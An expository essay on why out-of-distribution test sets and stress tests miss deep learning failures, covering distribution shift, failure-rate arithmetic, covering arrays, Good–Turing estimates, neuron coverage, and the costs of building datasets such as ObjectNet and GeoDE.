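# The limits of out-of-distribution test sets and stress tests for finding deep learning failures before deployment

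## What a test before release can be asked to show

Developers run out-of-distribution test sets and stress tests on deep learning systems before release to find failures that an ordinary accuracy score misses. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set contains labelled examples that a team deliberately gathers from a different source, or under different conditions, than the training data. A stress test uses inputs that the team has chosen or altered to probe one weakness or requirement, such as whether a pedestrian detector still works in fog. Developers of image classifiers, medical models, driverless cars and language models use both. The main difficulty with both is that the team chooses the test cases, and results on them may not hold for the cases the system meets after release, which depend on its users, the weather, the hospital or the road.

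### Training and the held-out test set

A deep learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To build an image classifier, a team collects images, pays people to label each one with the right answer, and runs a procedure that repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the labels and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error. Language models learn in much the same way, with the next word of a text as the label. Nobody writes rules for what a cat or a tumour looks like, so the finished model relies on whichever patterns in the training data reduced the error, and some of those patterns exist only in that data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors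 had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink would be missing for a patient no doctor had yet examined.

A large model can memorise its training examples, so its error on them is a poor guide to its error on other examples. Developers therefore keep back a held-out test set of labelled examples from the same source, which are not used in training, and measure the share that the finished model gets wrong. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), for this share to be a fair estimate of the model's average error on new cases, the test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. A distribution here is how often each kind of input occurs in a given setting. The best models now correctly read about 99.87% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic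 test collection. That figure predicts accuracy on more digits gathered the way MNIST's were, and it can't be used to predict how well a model would read an address on a wet parcel.

According to D'Amour and colleagues, a model's held-out score predicts its performance only on future data from the training distribution. They trained the same kind of model several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters. The resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores but behaved differently on stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. A team could not have told these models apart by their held-out scores alone.

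The error after release splits into parts, and a held-out test set measures only some of them:

error after release = held-out error + sampling gap + shift gap

The sampling gap is the difference between a model's error on a finite test set and its error on the whole distribution the set came from, and more test data shrinks it. The shift gap is the difference between the model's error on that distribution and its error on the one it meets after release. More test data from the original distribution does not change the shift gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the shift gap as an extra term that the standard theory leaves out because it assumes the two distributions are the same.

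Researchers still rely heavily on held-out scores. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues read 200 papers from leading vision and language conferences for *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022). They found that testing on data from the same source as the training data was common in both fields, more so in vision. Most papers gave no error bars and no analysis of which cases had failed. This may be good enough for comparing two learning methods, which Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish from judging whether a model suits a particular application. Regulators have to judge whether it does. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA, which oversees medical devices in the US, wrote that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, methods "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

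### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data distribution a model was trained on and the one it is later used on. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which part of the data changes and which stays fixed. Most of the examples below come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

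| What changes | Usual name | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Covariate shift | The right label for any given input | A classifier of cats and dogs learns from photographs and then meets cartoons |
| The class frequencies | Label shift | What each class looks like | A disease becomes more common after the team has collected its patient records |
| The relation between input and label | Concept shift | How often each input occurs | The usual name for a soft drink differs between regions of the United States |
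| The mix of subgroups | Subpopulation shift | What the cases in each subgroup look like | A model of satellite images learns mostly from one continent and then works mostly on another |

New classes are a harder case. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that can only answer "dog" or "cat", so either answer is wrong when the input is a fox.

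Real distribution shifts rarely occur one at a time. The textbook describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, without detecting the disease. It would also have scored almost perfectly on a held-out test set from the same two groups.

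Any argument from a test to performance after release has to assume something about how the two distributions are related. The same chapter describes a world in which the pictures stay the same but all cats are now called dogs and all dogs cats. No test on the old data could reveal the change, and neither could looking at the new pictures without their labels. A team that relies on a test to predict performance after release is assuming that no such change has happened, and it is usually assuming a good deal more.

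An edge case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary ones, that the system may handle wrongly. Edge cases can come from within the training distribution. A cyclist, a snowfall and an unlit road may each be common in the training data but almost never appear together. D'Amour and colleagues count shifted test sets as one type of stress test, but it is useful to distinguish the two terms. An OOD test set from a new hospital changes the scanners, patients and staff together. A stress test that adds blur to the same images changes only the blur, so a drop in accuracy has a known cause.

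### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

Software engineers distinguished two purposes of testing long before deep learning. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call them debug testing and operational testing. In debug testing, the tester picks inputs likely to expose defects, so that someone can fix them. In operational testing, the tester runs the software on inputs in the proportions expected in real use and estimates reliability from the number of failures. For a deep learning system, operational testing estimates the failure rate, which is the share of cases, hours or miles of real use in which the system fails. This rate refers to the target population, which is all the inputs the deployed system will receive, each counted as often as it occurs.

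A test built to find failures can be useless for estimating how often a model will fail in use, and the reverse can also be true. If a team fills a test set with hard cases and the model fails on 40% of them, that rate depends as much on which cases the team chose as on the model. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, point out that a test set that closely matches real use contains few failures when the network is accurate, so most of the labelling budget goes to examples the network gets right.

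Engineers have disagreed about which purpose should get the testing effort. The Cleanroom method of software development largely dropped debug testing, on the grounds that operational testing finds the most frequent failures first. Boris Beizer criticized the method for creating false confidence. Frankl and colleagues compared mathematically how reliable a program would be after each kind of testing, once developers had fixed every failure it exposed. Neither approach was better in every case. Debug testing does well when the tester's hunches about where the defects lie are correct, but it can also find many trivial failures and leave the program hardly more reliable than before. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, make the same criticism of automated searches for inputs that fool a neural network, because the testing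 effort can go to inputs that almost never occur in use.

A test can sometimes both find failures and estimate accuracy. DeepEST, a method from Guerriero and colleagues, selects tests from a large pool of unlabelled inputs from real use. It picks suspicious inputs, such as those on which the network has low confidence, more often than others, and then corrects the accuracy estimate for this bias. Across five pairings of network and dataset, it found 5 to 30 times more failures than existing sampling methods with the same number of tests, and its estimates were about as precise. The correction works because the pool reflects real use and each input's chance of selection is known. Test cases gathered by hand usually meet neither condition.

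A test that finds a failure can still prove more than one that finds none. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that one reproducible harmful answer is strong evidence that a language model is capable of producing it, whereas a test that finds no harmful answers is little evidence of whether some other prompt would produce one. Finding a harmful answer does not show how often users would see it.

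### The failure-rate formula

Both purposes meet in one formula. Divide the target population into conditions that do not overlap, and

failure rate = sum over conditions of P(condition) × P(failure given condition)

P(condition) is the share of real cases that meet the condition, and P(failure given condition) is the share of those cases that the system gets wrong. Suppose a driverless car encounters three kinds of scene, one of which is a closed freeway ramp (several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure in 2026).

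| Condition | Share of cases | Failures within the condition | Contribution to the failure rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 99% | 0.1% | 0.099% | 59% |
| Heavy rain | 0.9% | 2% | 0.018% | 11% |
| Closed ramp | 0.1% | 50% | 0.050% | 30% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.167% | 100% |

Closed ramps make up one case in a thousand but cause about 30% of the failures. A random test set is a poor way to discover this. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen cases include no closed ramp is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Such a test set would contain an average of between one and two failures across all conditions, and about one time in five it would contain none.

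Suppose the team now deliberately collects 200 closed ramps. The car fails on about 100 of them, which makes the weakness obvious. But the failure rate on this test set is 50%, roughly 300 times the real one. The test set supplies only one factor in the closed-ramp row, P(failure given closed ramp). To estimate how many failures the weakness will cause in use, the team also needs P(closed ramp), which must come from another source.

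Even that one factor depends on the 200 ramps being typical of closed ramps. If the team staged them all with the same orange cones, it has measured failures only on ramps closed with those cones. The textbook chapter mentions a roadside detector whose developers added images from a game engine to its training data. The detector worked well on test images from the engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture.

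*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark built from naturally occurring shifts, describes data as a weighted mixture from different sources, such as hospitals, wildlife cameras or world regions. In one example, a model that identifies land use from satellite images scored 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. This model would score about 53% on a test set with nine images from the Americas for every one from Africa, and about 35% if those proportions were reversed.

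*Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) argues that testing against a reference distribution, even one that matches the intended use, discourages developers from looking for edge cases. An accuracy score counts every example equally, so common inputs dominate it. If people appear in only a few of the test images, errors on people barely change the score, and the worst failures of a model that is 99% accurate may be in the remaining 1%. The score also counts all errors equally, although it is much worse for a car to misclassify a pedestrian than a can in the street.

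The paper argues from examples and does not measure what developers do, though the scarcity of error analysis in the 200 papers Hutchinson and colleagues examined is consistent with its account. The complaint about severity is correct, and the formula can take severity into account. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as harm multiplied by probability, and recommends datasets that state the severity of harm in each scenario. If a failure at a closed ramp does ten times the harm of any other failure, closed ramps account for 81% of the expected harm in the example above, up from 30% of the failures. Weighting failures by harm also narrows the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues, who worry about effort spent on failures that hardly ever happen. A rare failure deserves attention when its harm multiplied by its frequency is large,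 but for most edge cases nobody knows either number before release.

The formula goes wrong in three ways, the most basic being that the sum leaves out a condition. If nobody on the team thinks of closed ramps, the remaining rows give a failure rate of 0.117%, and nothing in the results shows that a condition is missing. Coverage is the share of relevant conditions, or of real use, that the test cases include, and a team cannot calculate it from its own list alone.

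Even when the list of cases is complete, a team that doesn't know how often each one occurs can misjudge the failure rate. If closed ramps make up 0.5% of cases instead of 0.1%, because the city has begun a season of roadworks, the failure rate more than doubles, to 0.367%, even though the car is no worse than before. To estimate the frequencies, the team needs a representative sample, meaning one from which it can estimate rates in the target population with a known error. Before release, there may be no real use to sample from.

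A test may also include too few cases of each condition to estimate the failure rate reliably. If it includes ten closed ramps and the true failure probability is 50%, anything from two to eight failures would be unsurprising, so the team's estimate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

Cost makes all three worse. People have to label the test cases by hand, which Guerriero and colleagues give as the reason test sets stay small. A team that samples at random needs about 10,000 cases to collect ten closed ramps, and several times as many if it separates day from night and cones from barriers. The money it spends on those cases can't go toward finding conditions that are not on the list.

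## Listing the conditions the system will meet

To decide what to test, a team first writes down the conditions in which the system is intended to operate. Engineers call this range of conditions the operational design domain, a term that comes from driving. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) quotes the standard definition, which includes limits on the environment, location and time of day, and any road or traffic features that the system needs or can't handle.

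### Factors, values and combinations

The team chooses factors, lists the values each one can take, and decides which combinations to allow. For a driverless car the factors might include weather, light, road type and traffic, and the values of weather might be clear, rain, snow and fog. For a model that reads chest X-rays they might include the scanner model, the patient's age group and whether the patient was standing or lying down. Developers of road vehicles can start from the international standards ISO 34503, for defining the domain, and ISO 34504, which supplies matching tags for driving scenarios. Factors such as rainfall vary continuously, so the team has to divide them into bands. If a single band covers everything from drizzle to a cloudburst, the team can mark rain as tested after one test in drizzle.

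A team can shorten the list by narrowing the domain. A car that never drives in snow needs few snow tests, but it must be able to recognise snow and stop safely. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out that safety guarantees no longer hold outside the domain, and that it is hard to tell when a system has left it. They also explain how a system can fail inside its domain, using the example of a detector of European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images. The detector may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it.

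The number of combinations grows very quickly as factors are added. Suppose the list has 12 factors with four values each. There are 4¹² = 16,777,216 ways to set all 12. At one minute per label, one person would need about 140 working years to label one example of each. There are far fewer combinations of only two or three factors. There are 66 ways to choose two factors and 16 ways to set their values, which makes 1,056 pairs. There are 220 ways to choose three factors and 64 ways to set their values, which makes 14,080 triples.

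### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of test cases in which every pair, or every triple, of values from different factors appears at least once. It can be small because each test case sets all the factors at once. With 12 factors of four values each, there are 1,056 pairs to cover, and each case includes 66 of them. At least 16 cases are necessary, because any two factors have 16 pairs of values and each case can include only one of them. In practice, a few dozen cases are enough.

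*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with four factors, two of which have three values and two of which have two. There are 36 full combinations, but nine tests cover every pair. An array of the same size for driving scenes could look like this:

| Test | Weather | Road | Light | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Freeway | Day | Light |
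| 2 | Clear | City street | Night | Heavy |
| 3 | Clear | Rural road | Day | Heavy |
| 4 | Rain | Freeway | Night | Heavy |
| 5 | Rain | City street | Day | Light |
| 6 | Rain | Rural road | Day | Heavy |
| 7 | Fog | Freeway | Day | Heavy |
| 8 | Fog | City street | Day | Heavy |
| 9 | Fog | Rural road | Night | Light |

These nine scenes include all 37 pairs of values but only 34 of the 60 triples. None shows a freeway in fog at night, so a car that fails only in those conditions would pass every test. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) acknowledges this limit and notes that testers usually combine covering arrays with other methods such as random sampling. Testers can also cover triples or larger groups, as far as the budget allows. With 12 factors of four values each, 30 tests chosen to cover the pairs would include at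 most 6,600 of the 14,080 triples.

Covering arrays suit ordinary software better than deep learning. A program with a faulty rule for fog at night will often fail every time the two occur together, so one test exposes the fault. A neural network may handle one foggy night scene correctly and fail on the next. Each combination also contains a huge number of different inputs. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that a camera could take at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different photographs at a resolution of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. Yet *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) points out that one image is enough to count a combination as covered.

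The method can still produce a harder test than random selection. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used combinatorial coverage to pick handwritten digits from MNIST that stressed a model more. Those images already existed, but a team that collects its own has to wait for fog on a rural road at night, or stage it. Some combinations that would raise coverage rarely occur, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, and Sahu and Carlan advise teams to filter these out.

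### Factors that nobody listed

A team can cover almost every combination on its list and still miss an important condition. Sahu and Carlan tested a model that marks the railway track in images taken from the front of trains and trams. The dataset included 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.71%. The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the model's score for overlap between the regions it marks and the correct ones fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Real fog might lower the score by more or less than this, but the coverage figure could not reflect any effect of fog because it counted only pairs of the listed labels.

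De Gelder and colleagues compare the list with recordings of real traffic. They used more than 40,000 km of driving that drones had filmed at six places on German motorways, and sorted it into ten categories of scenario, such as another car cutting in. They also used 18 tags for details such as the position and speed of nearby vehicles. Their formula for coverage counts up to n examples of each tag in each category:

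coverage = sum over tag–category pairs of min(n, examples found) ÷ (n × number of pairs)

Coverage was 100% even when each pair needed ten examples. But about 25% of the moments in the recordings belonged to none of the ten categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead closed the gap. This check can find situations missing from the list only if they appear in the recordings, and none of the 18 tags described the weather. Coverage also doesn't measure how often each combination occurs, so a team that wants a failure rate has to weight its results by a model of the domain.

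Some factors missing from a list of conditions are obvious only after a failure. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A team could test pedestrian detection in every kind of weather without thinking to list clothing colour as a factor.

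Koopman also describes a case where the right behaviour depends on how ordinary objects relate to each other. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it to "slow". These two scenes would have the same entry in a list that records only whether a scene contains a person, a pole and a stop sign.

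### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the car still misreads the road. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as electronic faults. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, depending on whether they are known and whether they cause hazardous behaviour.

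| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car handles a listed scenario safely | Developers assess the risk and change the design to reduce it |
| Unknown | The car would handle a scenario safely, but nobody has listed it | Developers must show that the remaining risk is low enough |

A list can't include unknown hazardous scenarios, because a scenario becomes known once someone thinks of it. Tests drawn from the list can reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, but they can't measure the risk from unknown ones. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman similarly warned that simulators and closed test tracks test only "things you have thought of".

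According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the original part of the standard is its explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe scenarios. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that developers need statistical evidence that the remaining risk from these scenarios is acceptable. One approach is to vary the details of scenarios systematically or at random and look for failures. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard does not give the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities. Sahu and Carlan add that the standard requires data that approximate the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

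The standard does warn against two mistakes. One is to treat the size of an area as a measure of risk, when it represents only the number of scenarios in the area. The other is to ignore dependence between a scenario and the condition that triggers a failure. Fog often forms at night, for example, so multiplying the share of driving in fog by the share of driving at night would underestimate how often a car meets both.

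### Estimating how much the list leaves out

Statistics offers a way to estimate how often the system will meet something new, even if nobody can say what it will be. It dates back to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The usual illustration is an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws balls one at a time, puts each one back, and asks how likely the next ball is to have a colour that has not come up yet. The Good–Turing estimate is

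chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ cases seen

Suppose a team logs 10,000 road scenes, sorts them into kinds, and finds that 180 kinds appear exactly once. The estimated share of new scenes whose kind is not in the log is 180 ÷ 10,000, or 1.8%. A fleet that meets a million scenes a day would meet about 18,000 such scenes daily. The car may handle many of them correctly, since the estimate only measures how often new kinds appear.

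The formula works because the order of the scenes does not matter, so any of them could have come last. A scene that came last would have been of a new kind only if no other scene in the log was of the same kind, which is true of 180 of the 10,000 scenes. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error is at most about 0.62 divided by the number of cases, whatever the distribution. For 10,000 scenes, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.8 percentage points.

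That guarantee requires the scenes to be independent random draws from the distribution the fleet will meet, and scenes in driving logs rarely are. A car that films the same roadworks for ten minutes records hundreds of similar scenes. The roadworks then count as a kind of scene seen many times, although the car met them only once, so the log looks more complete than it is. A log from Phoenix in July also gives a poor estimate of how often a car in Boston will meet something new in January.

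The estimate also requires a fixed way of sorting cases into kinds, and it depends heavily on which one the team picks. It is 100% if every scene counts as its own kind and zero if all scenes count as one kind. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted 1,533 short recordings from body sensors by activity, which gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 kinds, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With each finer sorting, a larger share of the recordings belonged to kinds with few examples. They also sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code, and about 95% of the admissions had a code that appeared fewer than five times.

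The factors a team sorts by also determine what can count as new. If the team ignores clothing, a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat belongs to a kind already in the log. The Good–Turing estimate can therefore account for unseen values and combinations of the factors the team sorts by, but not for a factor the team left out.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, ask when a team can stop looking for new types of scenario. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many random soccer cards it takes to complete a set. They add an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability, then simulate random draws until every type has appeared. In one made-up distribution with 45 known types of highway scenario, 46,561 samples were enough to find every type in 99% of simulations when the imaginary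 type had a probability of 0.0001. When its probability was 0.00001, the number rose to 512,982. A team with 50,000 samples could therefore stop if it cared only about types with a probability of at least 0.0001, but not if it also cared about types ten times rarer.

When the imaginary type is much rarer than the others, a short formula gives nearly the same answer. The chance of missing a type of probability p in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 1% when n is about 4.6 ÷ p. For p = 0.0001, that is about 46,000 draws. Similar arithmetic gives the number of cases needed to bound a failure rate.

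Hauer and colleagues admit that it is difficult to choose a suitable probability in advance, and that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios found in the mountains. Types that are each rare can also be common together. Suppose 1,000 types each have a probability of 0.00001. A team with 50,000 samples would miss about 600 of them. It could correctly conclude that no type with a probability of 0.0001 or more was missing, but a fleet that meets a million scenes a day would still meet the missing types about 6,000 times a day.

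### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman's 2018 talk applies this reasoning to repairs. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers drive a billion miles and fix every kind of surprise they see. How much the fixes help depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. Koopman compares 100 kinds with 100,000, assuming all kinds in each case are equally common.

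| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | About 100 | About 1,000 |
| Average miles between surprises before repairs | 1 million | 1 million |
| Average miles between surprises after repairs | Almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of driving and about 1,000 successful repairs lower the rate of surprises by only 1%. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because events that are each very unlikely together make up a large part of the total.

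The Good–Turing estimate can help a team tell these two cases apart. In both, the team sees about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. With 100 kinds, each kind appears about ten times and almost none appears just once. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 appear exactly once, so an estimated 99% of future surprises will be of an unseen kind.

Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and one of the slides has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The calculation also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. Training a car on one unusual construction site might improve its behaviour at others, which would make the rate fall faster. The rate could also fall more slowly, because repairs may not work. In the later essay on edge cases, Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman thinks developers have to find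 only enough edge cases that people will accept the remaining risk.

Re-running the same tests after each repair can only show that the system is free of the bugs those tests can find. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), citing Boris Beizer, call this the "pesticide paradox".

### Neuron coverage

Listing conditions takes a lot of work, so some researchers have tried to measure coverage inside the network instead. Software testers measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, because a test can't expose a fault in code it never runs. Code coverage is little use for a neural network, which runs much the same code on every input. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests cover. A neuron is a unit that computes one number, and it is covered if at least one test input raises that number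 above a chosen threshold. The 10,000 test images in MNIST covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

Researchers have since proposed finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines one that divides the range of values each neuron produced on the training data into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach, and another that counts the neurons that the tests push outside that range.

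High neuron coverage is a poor sign that a network is robust, meaning that it keeps giving the right answer when its input changes slightly. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports only a limited correlation between the two. There is good reason to expect this, because a network's output depends on many neurons acting together, and activating each one once leaves most of their combinations untested. Coverage also doesn't account for whether the network's answers were right. A set of clear daytime photographs could activate most of the neurons without including any fog.

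A team can also raise neuron coverage with images that no camera would take. Sahu and Carlan altered images of traffic signs to produce patterns of neuron activity that were missing from their test set. The model missed 3.33% of the stop signs in the original images and 98.33% in the altered ones. Sahu and Carlan take this as a sign that the method can uncover critical cases. These failures matter on the road only if a car would meet something like the altered images, and neuron coverage doesn't measure how likely that is.

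### Language models

Testers have no short list of factors to start from when a language model answers questions on any subject. Hodge and colleagues note that the operational design domain of a car that can drive anywhere is the whole world, and a general-purpose chatbot is in a similar position. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts that are 20 items long. Most are nonsense, but nobody can list the sensible ones, and users keep finding new uses after release. The input to a chatbot also includes the conversation so far, which depends partly on the model's own earlier replies.

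A team can still list languages, topics and prompt lengths and combine them with a covering array, but these factors may not determine whether an answer is safe. Questions about a drug's dose for an adult and for a newborn can have the same language, topic and length. The Good–Turing estimate similarly depends on how the team groups prompts. Nearly every long prompt is unique, so the estimate is close to 100% if each wording counts as its own kind, but it may be close to zero if the team sorts prompts into 20 broad topics.

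The National Academies report concludes that existing methods for mathematically verifying neural networks can't feasibly scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for models of this size. A company can give its model a narrower job, such as answering questions about bank accounts, and list the conditions for that job. This limits what the model should answer, but customers can still type anything, so the tests also have to include requests unrelated to banking.

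## Collecting and labelling an out-of-distribution test set

Once a team has listed the conditions it cares about, it needs labelled examples of them. It has to choose a shift, find or stage the inputs, write and apply labelling rules, settle disagreements, remove duplicates and document the result. A photograph of a household object costs about a dollar or less, while one test case for a medical or programming model can take an expert several days.

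### Choosing the shift

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers on photographs designed to differ from their training data. Many classifiers of the time had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs that mostly show objects in their usual places and positions. Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph objects at home, using a randomly assigned room (out of four), camera angle (out of three) and rotation (out of 50). Because the rooms were random, a classifier could no longer use a kitchen background to help identify a kettle.

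Six classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on the same classes in ImageNet. The team had recorded each photograph's room, angle and rotation, so they could trace much of the drop to these factors. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 20 points for rotation and about 15 points each for room and angle. Later models trained on far larger web collections do much better on ObjectNet. Random assignment of these factors produces scenes that people rarely photograph, such as an upside-down chair in a bathroom, so a failure rate on ObjectNet doesn't estimate the failure rate of any product.

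For WILDS, Koh and colleagues instead reworked ten existing datasets from real applications so that the test examples came from new hospitals, cameras, countries or users. In 2020, a standard model for finding tumours in tissue images scored 93.2% on new images from the hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% on images from another hospital. The score on the other hospital's images had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs, so a team that trained only one model could have measured a much smaller or larger drop.

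WILDS includes only datasets on which accuracy fell substantially. It leaves out several real shifts that did little harm, including one between locations in a dataset for recognising objects on the road. WILDS therefore shows that real shifts can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

A model can also score lower on shifted data because the new examples are harder. Koh and colleagues describe a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to tell apart, so a model might do worse in a new region even if it had been trained on images from there. To separate this difficulty from the effect of the shift, they trained a second model on data that included the new region and tested both models on the same images. The second model scored 63.3% and the first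 49.6%, so the shift itself caused a large drop. This comparison needs labelled training data from the new region, which a team preparing a release may not have.

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) built *GeoDE* to test how well models recognise everyday objects from different parts of the world. They wanted objects that look different in different places, but couldn't be sure which ones do without already having a geographically varied collection. They searched two older collections for likely candidates and settled on 40 classes, including stoves, houses and dustbins. Since they looked for objects that vary, the regional differences they found are probably larger than those for household objects in general.

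### Finding or staging the inputs

Barbu and colleagues received 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and discarded about 48% of them. Each photograph took around 1.5 minutes, and workers were paid about $10 an hour. Labour therefore cost about 25 cents per photograph, or 48 cents for each of the 50,000 they kept, and about $24,000 in total. This excludes the cost of building the phone software and checking every photograph by hand.

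About 23% of the photographs showed the object on a screen because the worker didn't own one. Another 20% came from central workplaces where many workers photographed objects against the same backgrounds. Barbu and colleagues removed the pictures of screens because models recognised the objects in them very easily, and removing them lowered the models' scores on the finished set. They also dropped 107 of the original 420 kinds of object, such as beds, which are hard to move, fire alarms, which are unsafe to handle, and golf clubs, which few workers had. A team testing a household robot would need another source of images for most of these.

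GeoDE contains 61,940 photographs from more than 4,500 workers in six world regions. Each photograph cost $1.08, including quality checks but not the researchers' time, for a total of about $67,000. There are on average 258 photographs of each class from each region, enough to measure accuracy for that class and region to within about six percentage points. CLIP, an early OpenAI model that matches images with text, recognised 85.8% of the objects from Europe and 78.7% of those from Africa. Its accuracy on stoves was 95% in the Americas and 67% in East Asia.

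The instructions for GeoDE required a well-lit, unobstructed object that filled at least a quarter of the picture. A blind user pointing a phone at a dark kitchen shelf would take a very different photograph. Most of the African pictures came from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, partly because the company that ran the collection already had workers there. GeoDE shows that accuracy varies by region, but the 78.7% is not an estimate of accuracy for Africa as a whole.

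### The cost of a rare condition

Some conditions can't be staged safely or convincingly, and Hodge and colleagues note that some safety-critical data are too dangerous or expensive to collect. The remaining option is to search recordings of real use. Suppose a condition appears in one recording in 10,000 and the team wants 400 examples:

recordings to screen = 400 × 10,000 = 4,000,000

screening time = 4,000,000 × 2 seconds ≈ 2,200 hours

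That is more than a year of full-time work before anyone labels anything. With 400 independent examples, the 95% margin of error on a failure rate near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.049

or about five percentage points either way, for one condition. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples, and so about 8,900 hours of screening.

Human screeners also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag one ordinary recording in a thousand, the 400 real examples will be mixed with about 4,000 false ones, and someone has to check them all.

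An automatic filter can reduce the number of recordings people have to screen. Suppose it flags 1% of recordings and catches 80% of the real examples. The team now needs five million recordings to get its 400 examples, but people look at only 50,000 of them, which takes about 28 hours. The 20% of examples the filter misses may be the hardest, however. If the system under test fails on 10% of the examples the filter catches and 60% of those it misses, its true failure rate in the condition is 20%, but the rate measured on the test set will be 10%. The filter is especially likely to miss the hardest examples when it and the system learned from similar data. The team can check for this by screening a random sample of the rejected recordings, but 100,000 of them would contain only about two real examples.

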